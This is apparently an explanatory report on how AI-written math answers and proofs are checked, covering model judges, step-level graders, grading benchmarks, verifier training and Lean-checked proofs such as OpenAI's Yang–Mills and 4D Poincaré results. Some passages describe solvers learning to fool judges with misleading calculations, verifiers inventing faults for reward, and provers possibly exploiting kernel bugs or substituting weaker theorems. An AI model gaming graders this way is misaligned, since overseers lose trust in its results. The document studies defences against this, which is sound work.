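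### Countdown puzzles and integrals

Even when a check can settle whether an answer is correct, a language model may carry it out badly. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two kinds of problem that a program can check exactly. In a Countdown puzzle, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7. A program can check the answer (7 × 3) − 2 by doing the arithmetic and confirming that it uses only the given numbers. The other kind of problem asks for an integral, a function whose derivative is a given expression, so a program can check the answer by differentiating it. For example, if the proposed integral of x cos x is x sin x + cos x, its derivative is sin x + x cos x − sin x, which simplifies to x cos x.

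The researchers used one copy of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to judge solutions without an answer key, and trained another copy to write solutions that the judge would accept. They also checked the solutions with a program to see when the judge was wrong.

The Countdown experiments compared four sets of instructions for the judge. With each set, the judge at first rejected nearly all wrong solutions. With three of them, the solver then learned to get wrong solutions accepted, for example by including misleading calculations, and the share of wrong solutions the judge rejected fell sharply. Only the most explicit instructions kept the judge reliable throughout training. With those, the solver improved by about 20%, as much as when the program was the judge.

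On simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of the wrong answers and rejected about 10% of the correct ones. Some of the wrong acceptances may have been correct answers in a format the program couldn't read. The solver still improved, although the rate of wrong acceptances rose slowly during training. After training on practice problems it had written itself, the model scored 43% on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, an improvement of 8%.

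In another experiment, GPT-4o judged a solver that scored 50% on the exam, compared with GPT-4o's own 42%. After training on GPT-4o's verdicts, the solver scored 67%. GPT-4o was also harder to fool than the small judge. This is further evidence that a grader can give useful verdicts on problems it often can't solve. But the exam has only 20 questions, and the solver's improvement doesn't show how often GPT-4o's individual verdicts were right.

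A program could have judged both tasks without making arithmetic mistakes or being misled by explanations. A model judge is more useful for reading an answer in an unexpected format. It can then pass the expression to a program to check.

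## Checking written proofs step by step

To grade a mathematical proof written in ordinary language, a grader has to follow the argument. A program can check an integral by differentiating it, but it can't run such a proof. Many proofs also have no final answer to compare with a key, because the question already states what the solver has to prove.

Suppose a question asks for a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 24 whenever n is odd, and a generator writes:

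1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so the product is divisible by 4.
3. One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, and the product is even, so it is divisible by 6.
4. The product is divisible by 4 and by 6, so it is divisible by 24.

Step 4 is wrong, because 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. A grader can find this error by looking at step 4 alone, without knowing a correct proof. Testing the proof's conclusion on some numbers wouldn't expose the error, because the conclusion is true. For n = 3, 5 and 7, the expression equals 24, 120 and 336, all multiples of 24.

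Each step of a proof has to follow from the assumptions, the earlier steps and known results. A grader can therefore check a long proof one step at a time, taking the earlier steps as given.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module on its own, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. In one proof, for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an early module established that a set S could not contain both a number and its negative. A later module took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second, and a grader can see the error from the two statements alone.

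On 200 olympiad-level proofs, the modular method and ordinary grading of the whole text each found about 90% of the wrong steps. On 100 research papers with errors that their authors had later corrected, the modular method found clearly more of the errors than ordinary grading did. This fits the researchers' explanation that models get worse at a task as their input gets longer.

### When the proof leaves something out

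A shorter proof of the same claim might read, "n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), and it follows that this is divisible by 24 when n is odd." Both parts are true. But to confirm the second, a grader has to notice that n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8, and then account for the factor of 3. These steps are most of the proof, and a grader who can't supply them can't tell whether the gap is harmless or hides a mistake like the one in step 4.

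*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) has a model go through a proof and write out the full argument for each step, filling in gaps and tracking what comes from the proof and what comes from elsewhere. The model marks a step as verified if it can complete the argument and as flawed only if it can name a specific error; otherwise the step stays open. If the model stops making progress while any step is still open, it rejects the proof.

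Sun tested this on 21 research-level proofs that experts had judged, 10 of them invalid. Grading each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10, and the step-by-step method caught all of them. With so few proofs, this difference could be chance. The step-by-step method also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. One of these relied on a property that specialists assume by convention for a certain kind of mathematical group. The model did not recognize this convention, so it did not accept the property.

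How much a proof may leave out depends on its intended reader. A strict grader that lacks that reader's background will reject good proofs, while a lenient one will accept proofs with gaps that nobody could fill.

### Small errors over many steps

If every step must pass, a grader is more likely to reject a correct proof the longer it is, just as with long answers in which every claim must pass. Suppose a grader passes a correct step 95% of the time and its errors are independent. A flawless nine-step proof then has a $0.95^9$, or 63%, chance of passing, and a flawless 20-step proof has a 36% chance. To pass 90% of flawless nine-step proofs, the grader would have to pass nearly 99% of correct steps.

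The same false alarms make the grader look better on flawed proofs. If one of the nine steps is wrong and the grader catches it half the time, it rejects the proof with probability $1 - 0.5 \times 0.95^8$, or 67%. In a quarter of those rejections, it has flagged only correct steps.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) saw a loss of this kind in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. They had a model split proofs into steps, judge each step given the rest of the proof, and accept a proof only if every step passed. A larger share of the accepted proofs were correct than when the model judged each proof as a whole, but it rejected so many correct proofs that its overall accuracy fell.

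A grader can also decline to give a verdict. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which models rewrote solutions as lists of steps, which judge models then certified or declined. On difficult science questions, the share of answers that matched the key was 31 percentage points higher among certified answers, but the system certified only 35% of attempts. On a mathematics contest, the share was 46 points higher, but the system certified only 21%. In a sample of 88 problems, 52 never reached a judge because the model hadn't built a valid list of steps.

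Much of this gain may come from picking out the easier questions. A simpler method solves each problem several times and keeps the answers that recur most consistently. When this method kept 35% of the answers and generated about as much text as the step checker, 82.9% of the kept answers were right, compared with 87.6% for the step checker. The difference could be due to chance. Other models accepted only 61% to 68% of the certified chains of steps, so some chains may have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

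### From labelled steps to Hard2Verify

Researchers began to check individual steps partly because generators often reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used human-labelled steps to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The labels, known as PRM800K, became a standard training set. ProcessBench (2024) tests whether such checkers can find the first wrong step in a solution. Its problems range from school exercises to olympiad questions, but only about 10% are open-ended. The rest have a final answer that a checker could work out or have memorized.

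*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 problems from recent contests, and mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, depends on an earlier mistake or uses a result without enough justification. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

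Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. The measure is the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates, which is low if either rate is low. Pandit and colleagues argue that process reward models learn whether a step could lead to a correct final answer rather than whether the step is correct. This difference would matter more on open-ended problems.

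GPT-5 was the best of the 29 checkers. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5% on individual steps and 89.7% on whole answers, where a single wrong step makes the answer wrong. It scored lower, 70.6%, on finding the first wrong step.

Weak graders accepted nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B had a balanced accuracy of 54% on steps, and the harmonic mean of its accuracies on correct and wrong steps was 18%. These figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 10% of the wrong ones.

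The same calculation shows that GPT-5's errors were not independent. It accepted at most about 94% of the correct steps, so with independent errors it would have accepted no more than 59% of flawless nine-step answers, but it accepted at least 86% of them. Its false alarms were probably concentrated in a few answers, so checking many steps led it to reject far fewer flawless answers than independent errors would have.

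Many of the mistakes that Pandit and colleagues examined were gaps that a grader had accepted. In one answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation between polynomials held at a single point, then treated it as true everywhere. That doesn't follow, since x and x², for example, are equal at x = 1 but not at x = 2. The grader, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted this step.

The strong graders GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were better at finding a proof's first error when they had to label every step than when they had to name the error directly. Gemini's balanced accuracy rose from 52% to 66%. More reasoning raised the harmonic mean for the open model gpt-oss-120B from 61 to 75, but a majority vote over up to 16 quick gradings by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

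### Is checking a proof easier than writing one?

Pandit and colleagues also had the three generators grade their own answers. For each answer, they compared the share of steps the model wrote correctly with the share it judged correctly. All three models judged more steps correctly than they wrote correctly on all but a few problems.

This comparison favors the grader. If 60% of a model's steps are correct, a grader that passes every step grades 60% of them correctly, which equals the model's writing score. To beat that score, the grader only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones.

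Counting whole proofs instead of steps can make the gap between checking and solving look even larger. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 fully correct answers out of 72, so a grader that rejected every answer would be right 94% of the time and would seem far better at checking than Claude was at solving.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reached the opposite conclusion. On multiple-choice questions, programming and other problems, models often checked answers less accurately than they solved the problems. For a model's grading accuracy to exceed its solving accuracy, it has to grade more than 90% of answers correctly if it solves 90% of the problems, but only more than 10% if it solves 10%. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the tasks and measures differ.

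Solving contest problems well doesn't guarantee good grading either. Barkallah and colleagues cite a result in which Gemini Deep Think graded IMO proofs with only 50% accuracy, though it had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. This figure can't be directly compared with a contest score, because grading accuracy depends on how many grades there are to choose from and how often each one is correct.

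The two error rates are more informative than any of these comparisons. In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed a larger share of errors in its own answers than in other models' answers, and GPT-5 also missed the largest share in Gemini's answers. All three models caught the largest share of errors in Claude's answers, which fits the earlier finding that weaker generators make more obvious mistakes. Models that were better at solving hard problems also tended to be better graders. Checking each step locally still requires mathematical skill, because the grader has to recognise a misused theorem or fill a gap.

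### Giving partial credit

Mathematics contests usually award up to seven points for a proof, so a grader also has to decide how many points an incomplete proof should get. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* using ProofBench, a set of 145 contest problems and 435 proofs by three models. Experts graded every proof. When two experts graded the same proof, their scores differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time.

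Each problem has a marking scheme and a reference solution, which serves as the answer key. For one problem about polynomials, the scheme gives one point for reducing it to a simpler case and two for each of the three steps that follow. A proof with a flawed final lemma can earn at most five points. The table shows how far, on average, the models' scores were from the experts'.

| Grader | No help | Key | Marking scheme | Key and scheme |
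|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model more than the key did. Only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone, and for GPT-5 the difference was too small to matter. With neither, all the models gave too many points on average, and o3 was most lenient on the worst proofs.

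Part of the improvement comes from using the experts' distribution of points. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts graded with them. When the researchers gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its scores moved further from the experts'. The same incomplete proof can get different marks under two reasonable schemes, so some of the remaining error is disagreement about how many points each step is worth.

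*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at what unaided graders get wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it almost never gave a score below 3, so it couldn't distinguish a worthless attempt from one that had made real progress. The researchers point out that an unfinished proof may follow a different route from the grader's own. Knowing how to solve the problem one way doesn't tell the grader how close the other route is to succeeding.

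RefGrader collects several reference solutions and picks the one most like the proof it has to grade. It makes a rubric by breaking that solution into its main ideas and dividing the seven points among them, then grades the proof. The reference solution was useful mainly as material for the rubric. On proofs from MathArena, a project that publishes models' contest solutions with human grades, the average error was 2.32 points without help, 2.27 with a similar reference solution, and 1.26 with a rubric based on intermediate results.

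This may explain why Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues found that keys and rubrics added little when the grader only had to accept or reject a proof. Unaided graders already do this better than the rest of the job, though still not reliably. In one of their tests, GPT-5 judged 48 proofs by a weaker model on two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). All 48 had serious errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. Giving it a correct solution didn't fix this, and neither did taking the majority of five verdicts.

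*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, describes a related weakness in model graders. They sometimes pointed out a fatal error and still gave generous credit, as if a proof were a collection of separate true statements. A grader can find an error by checking a single step, but to decide how many marks to deduct, it must see how much of the proof depends on that step.

Scores also allow a grader to choose the best of several proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts graded all 464. Their grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 gradings made with the key and scheme. The proofs it chose averaged 4.14 points out of 7. Those chosen by a yes-or-no grader, which can't rank proofs it gives the same verdict, averaged 2.48. Always choosing the proof with the highest expert score would have averaged 4.62.

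However, only 14 of these 29 problems had a proof worth at least six points. For the other 15, choosing better only meant picking a less flawed proof. When Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and counted only correct proofs, seven-point grading had no consistent advantage.

They also found that sets of graded proofs can contain shortcuts. On the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts, they tried a rule that rejects a proof if the problem mentions a triangle and otherwise accepts it only if it contains a line of dashes. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It works because models are bad at geometry and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with dashes. A grader could therefore score well on such a set partly by recognising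 which model wrote the proof.

### Planted errors

One way to avoid this is to start with a correct proof and add errors to it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for Trojan-Bench, published in October. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and added errors that should lower the grade by a certain number of points. The human-made set has 48 proofs. The most common errors were logical gaps, followed by misapplied theorems.

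The researchers measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. Models given the reference solution and marking scheme stayed below 0.70, a common minimum for automatic scoring in education, and models without them reached at most 0.53.

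Some smaller models did worse when given the reference solution and scheme. For single gradings, Qwen3-8B's average agreement fell from 0.18 to 0.08, and GPT-5-mini's fell slightly from 0.46 to 0.42. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

The way the test was built may also contribute. Each flawed proof is an edited version of a correct one, so much of it resembles the reference solution, and a grader that compares the two loosely will award the points. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave over a point too many with the reference solution and marking scheme, and about half a point too few without them. In ProofBench, where the errors were the generators' own, grading models were too generous without help, and a marking scheme corrected most of this.

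Ospanov and colleagues also propose a grading method, MABGrader. For each grade from 0 to 7, a model writes an argument that the proof deserves that grade. The same model then rates how fair these arguments are, returning most often to grades that have high ratings or that it has seldom considered. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose to 0.63, from 0.46 with a majority vote using ProofGrader's instructions. For the best of the four models tested, agreement stayed at 0.66.

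The set covers only six problems, so misunderstanding one of them can greatly lower a model's agreement. It also doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026. But it tests the ability to find a small fault in an otherwise well-written proof, which graders of strong generators need.

### Checking the reported faults

Developers can also train a grader to find faults in proofs without a reference solution. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such a grader, which they call a verifier. Experts first gave model-written proofs a score of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier had to list the problems in each proof and predict the experts' score. Its reward was one minus the difference between the two scores.

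If the experts scored a proof 0, the verifier gets the full reward for predicting 0, even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. It could therefore learn to recognise bad proofs by their style and invent the faults it reports.

To close the loophole, the researchers trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, on a sample of reports that experts had rated. It judges whether the faults in the verifier's report are real and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented fault received no reward. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate. The meta-verifier itself gave these ratings, so they are weaker evidence than expert ratings would be.

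The second check is easier than the first because a reported fault in a proof, like a reported security flaw in code, is usually easy to confirm. In the 24-divisibility proof, for example, anyone could confirm a report that step 4 fails for the number 12.

This makes it practical to check the same proof many times. Suppose a verifier detects a subtle error only 10% of the time. If 64 checks are independent, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the verifier also reports a false error in 5% of its checks of a correct proof, at least one of 64 checks will report one 96% of the time. A grader that rejected every proof with a reported error would therefore reject almost all proofs, correct or not, unless it had a way to dismiss false errors.

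Shao and colleagues used the two checks to label new proofs automatically. The verifier read each proof several times, and the meta-verifier assessed each reported fault several times. If enough of the reports with the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no reported fault held up, it got a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and the researchers report that they agreed well with expert judgement.

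They also trained the model to write proofs and check them. Before this training, it tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, according to expert graders. The proofs that experts judged fully correct had passed all 64 of the model's own checks.

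A second check can only remove false alarms. If the verifier misses the same error in every reading, the error never reaches the meta-verifier, and the automatic label will be wrong. Training on such labels could then make the verifier more likely to miss that kind of error. Some evidence suggests that training can improve a grader's judgements without improving its mathematical ability. When Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues trained a model on human verdicts, its judgements of proofs improved. But on problems with a known final answer, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer hardly changed. They suspect the model mostly learned to spot signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications.

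Labels from outside the model can reduce this risk. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a model wrote each proof in both ordinary language and Lean, and Lean's checker labelled the steps. A second model discarded failures that came only from the formal syntax. This produced 152,000 labelled steps without human graders. A small model trained on them correctly labelled 74.7% of the steps in 200 new proofs, up from 48.2% before training. The same model trained on PRM800K reached 60.3%. The new proofs came from the same project, which probably favoured the model trained on the project's data, but that model also did better on three of four outside tests.

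## Proofs checked by computer

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check down to the basic rules of logic. The author has to fill every gap that an ordinary proof would leave to its reader, so no grader has to decide whether a gap is harmless. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is now Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

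Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem twelve_divides (m : ℕ) (h : 24 ∣ m) : 12 ∣ m :=
  Nat.dvd_trans (show 12 ∣ 24 by decide) h
```

The first line is the statement that, for any natural number m, if 24 divides m, then 12 divides m. The letter h stands for the assumption that 24 divides m.

The second line is the proof. It uses `Nat.dvd_trans`, a theorem from Lean's library: if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c. To use it, the author has to prove both conditions. The command `decide` proves by calculation that 12 divides 24, and h supplies the proof that 24 divides m. Lean matches these with the theorem, taking a as 12, b as 24 and c as m, so the conclusion is that 12 divides m, as the first line requires.

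The same method could not prove the reverse, that 24 divides every multiple of 12, because it would need a proof that 24 divides 12, and that calculation would fail. Lean would also reject step 4 of the flawed proof about n³ − n, because no theorem leads from "divisible by 4 and by 6" to "divisible by 24".

Some proofs are pure calculation. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives the example of 1 + 1 = 2, whose whole proof is the word `rfl`. Lean calculates both sides and confirms they are the same.

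### Why the checker needs no insight

A small part of Lean, the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. Commands such as `decide` only help to build a proof, which the kernel then checks against a fixed set of rules. This check requires no understanding of why the theorem is true or how anyone thought of the argument.

It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used AI systems to prove that cryptographic code was correct. They didn't have to trust these systems, because the kernel checked every proof.

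The kernel is also no less reliable on long proofs because, unlike a model that judges a proof step by step, it makes no random errors that could add up.

A proof's length affects how much computing it takes to check. Proofs written by AI can be enormous, although lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a Lean proof to a short certificate. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel may never finish checking some contrived inputs. Simon, Eble and Radons (2026), in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, suggest setting a time limit and rejecting any proof that exceeds it. This may reject some correct proofs, but it doesn't let wrong ones through.

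The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, which can let the checker accept a proof of something false. Such bugs matter more when AI systems write the proofs, because a system trained to get proofs accepted might learn to exploit one. A second, independently written kernel offers some protection, because a false proof would have to get past both programs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, notes that users can export proofs and check them separately.

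### What the checker leaves to people

A proof that passes the kernel establishes the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the author wrote "n is greater than 3" instead of "n is 3 or more", the theorem would no longer cover cubes. Lean would accept a correct proof of this weaker theorem, and only someone who read the statement carefully would notice the missing case.

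The meaning of a statement also depends on the definitions of its words. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including some exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. According to Xena, the definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of code, and nobody Xena had met claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

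According to Xena, the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But this is only a partial check, because a mistake that added something extra to the list would make the theorem weaker but still true.

Finally, people have to check what the proof assumes. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and an author could add the desired theorem as an axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets an author leave out part of a proof. A program can easily detect both.

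Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package site, Reservoir, automates part of the audit. The user puts the intended theorem in one file and the submitted proof in another, and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator then checks that the proof establishes that theorem using only those axioms, so a generator can't substitute an easier theorem unnoticed. A second kernel can also check the proof. People still have to make sure that the theorem in the first file is the one they want.

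### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed a type of theory that physicists now use to describe the strong nuclear force. Physicists relied on the quantum version for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean-checked proof of this for the pure theory, which describes the carriers of the force without matter. The proof doesn't cover the "mass gap", the other half of the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory.

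OpenAI asked a committee of five outside experts to review the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe checking whether the definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. The written version was 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

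The committee found a problem that the kernel could not have detected. The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The theorem's conditions were a partial check, because a theory other than Yang–Mills might also meet them. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues say that a computer can settle whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced.

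They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. Lean can't check this either, because it can trace which formal theorems a proof uses but not whose ideas they came from.

The committee drew criticism for withholding OpenAI's material during the review. On 25 November it released everything it still held, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems. It still thought a short review before release was valuable, but wanted physicists to agree on a policy that would apply to everyone.

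### An exotic four-dimensional sphere

The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, because two coordinates specify a position on it. A four-dimensional sphere is the analogous space that needs four coordinates. Two spaces have the same topology if their points can be matched one to one by a map that is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly equivalent if at least one such map is also smooth in both directions, meaning roughly that it has no corners or sudden changes in slope.

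GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) gives y = x³ as an example of a map that passes the first test but fails the second. The map is smooth, and its inverse, the cube root, is continuous. But the graph of the cube root is vertical at zero, so the inverse isn't smooth there.

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that every smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it, meaning that some map between them is smooth in both directions. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing an exotic sphere, which has the same topology but is not smoothly equivalent. A checker can verify a subset-sum answer by adding the selected numbers, but verifying this counterexample requires a proof that no map between the exotic sphere and the ordinary one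 is smooth in both directions. Finding one map that isn't smooth, like the cube root, is not enough, because another map might be. The Lean file contains the required proof.

OpenAI released six papers with the formal proof. According to GeekRadar, the lead paper uses Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, to tell the exotic spheres from the ordinary one. The Lean proof instead uses a count of mathematical objects called monopoles. It proves that the conjecture is false but doesn't check the lead paper's argument. The papers also contain results that the formal theorem doesn't cover, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres, and specialists have begun to examine them.

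*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) shows what auditing a formal statement involves. Go Check Yourself (GCY), a small independent site, compared OpenAI's version of the conjecture with the standard one and scanned 327,902 lines of Lean code. It found no placeholders or added axioms outside the file that poses the problem. When it published these results on 5 December, the site had not yet run the proof or inspected every intermediate definition. However, GeekRadar cites a separate public report that Lean had accepted the proof using only the standard axioms.

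Auditors of a disproof have to check that the conjecture isn't stated too broadly, because that would make it easier to refute. The Lean version doesn't explicitly require the space to be compact, which roughly means that it doesn't go on forever or have missing edges. Leaving out such a condition could allow an irrelevant counterexample, but here it makes no difference, because OpenAI's code requires an exotic sphere to have the same topology as the ordinary sphere, which is compact.

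### The cost of translation

Translating a written proof into a formal one used to take years. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. The Liquid Tensor Experiment began because the mathematician Peter Scholze wanted to check a proof. It took a large team from December 2020 to July 2022, according to *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026).

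AI systems now do much of this work, which researchers call autoformalization. In January 2026, a project translated large parts of a topology textbook in two weeks. In September, Anthropic announced the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had taken 11 days, and OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Thakker (2026) reports in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* that verifying OpenAI's result in Lean took 17 hours, compared with a historical 40 hours for a single textbook page.

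These times don't measure the full cost, since a project may run many AI agents at once on expensive computers. Line counts are also a poor measure of progress. The Fermat project produced more than a million lines a day, but AI systems often write longer proofs than necessary. An AI translation of a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions was about 500,000 lines long before editing cut it to 200,000.

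### Whether the translation is faithful

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks. One is to produce any proof of a given formal statement that Lean accepts, using a written proof as a guide. The other is to translate the text faithfully, including every definition and argument. An AI system can succeed at the first task even if the written proof is wrong.

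Suppose a model has to formalize the flawed proof that n³ − n is divisible by 24 when n is odd. It could replace the faulty step with a correct argument, and Lean would accept the new proof because it is correct. A grader who took this as confirmation of the original proof would give full marks to an argument that doesn't work.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. That is no reason to doubt the formal theorem, but the written argument still needs checking.

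They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no program can translate every text faithfully. This limit concerns the hardest cases, so a grader can't use it to estimate how often current systems mistranslate ordinary proofs.

The evidence on that is limited. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena looked at 290 results with Lean code and found that in around 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For a paper that claimed to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem from 1960, the main theorem in the code was only a corollary from the paper. These are not translation errors, because OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main results. But a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily be misled.

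*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports on HumanLean, an effort to flag mismatches between AI proofs and their formal versions. A test on nine papers found no errors. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if one paper in five had a mismatch, a random sample of nine would contain none 13% of the time.

A failed translation is also hard to interpret, because the written proof may be wrong, the model may have failed to fill a gap, or the library may lack a definition. A grader who rejected every proof that a model couldn't formalize would reject some correct ones.

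### Work with no formal version

Most mathematicians still write and teach in ordinary language. In 2025 Ma and colleagues cited this and the difficulty of automatic translation as reasons to grade proofs in their original wording. Translation has improved much since then, but more than half of the papers in OpenAI's October release still had no Lean code.

Lean's main library contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, but it lacks some of the concepts used in current research. Xena describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needed more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the library just to state it.

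Even when a formal version exists, it may not be enough to determine the grade. Lean can show which steps are missing from an incomplete contest proof, but not how many points those steps are worth.

Some work outside mathematics can also be stated formally. De Moura describes an AI system that translated zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and proved the translated code correct for every possible input. Such a proof is possible because people can state exactly what the program must do. For example, decompressing a compressed file must return the original.

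Nobody has a comparable definition of good medical advice or a persuasive essay. A computer could check a formal proof of a factual claim, but somebody would still have to find out whether the proof's assumptions were true. For example, a proof that the Harbour Museum closed because of a flood would need an axiom such as "everything on the museum's website is true".

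## Using a grader's verdicts to select answers and train models

Developers also use graders' verdicts to pick one of many answers, to guide revisions and to reward models in training. These uses require more accuracy than measuring an average does.

Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a generator makes 64 attempts at a problem, all of them wrong, and the grader's errors are independent, the chance that the grader accepts at least one is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%.

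Now suppose there are 100 problems. On 70 of them, each of the generator's attempts has a 50% chance of being right, and it can never solve the other 30. It keeps trying each problem until the grader accepts an answer or it runs out of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 3 | 62 |
| 5 | 65 | 10 | 25 |
| 64 | 67 | 32 | 1 |

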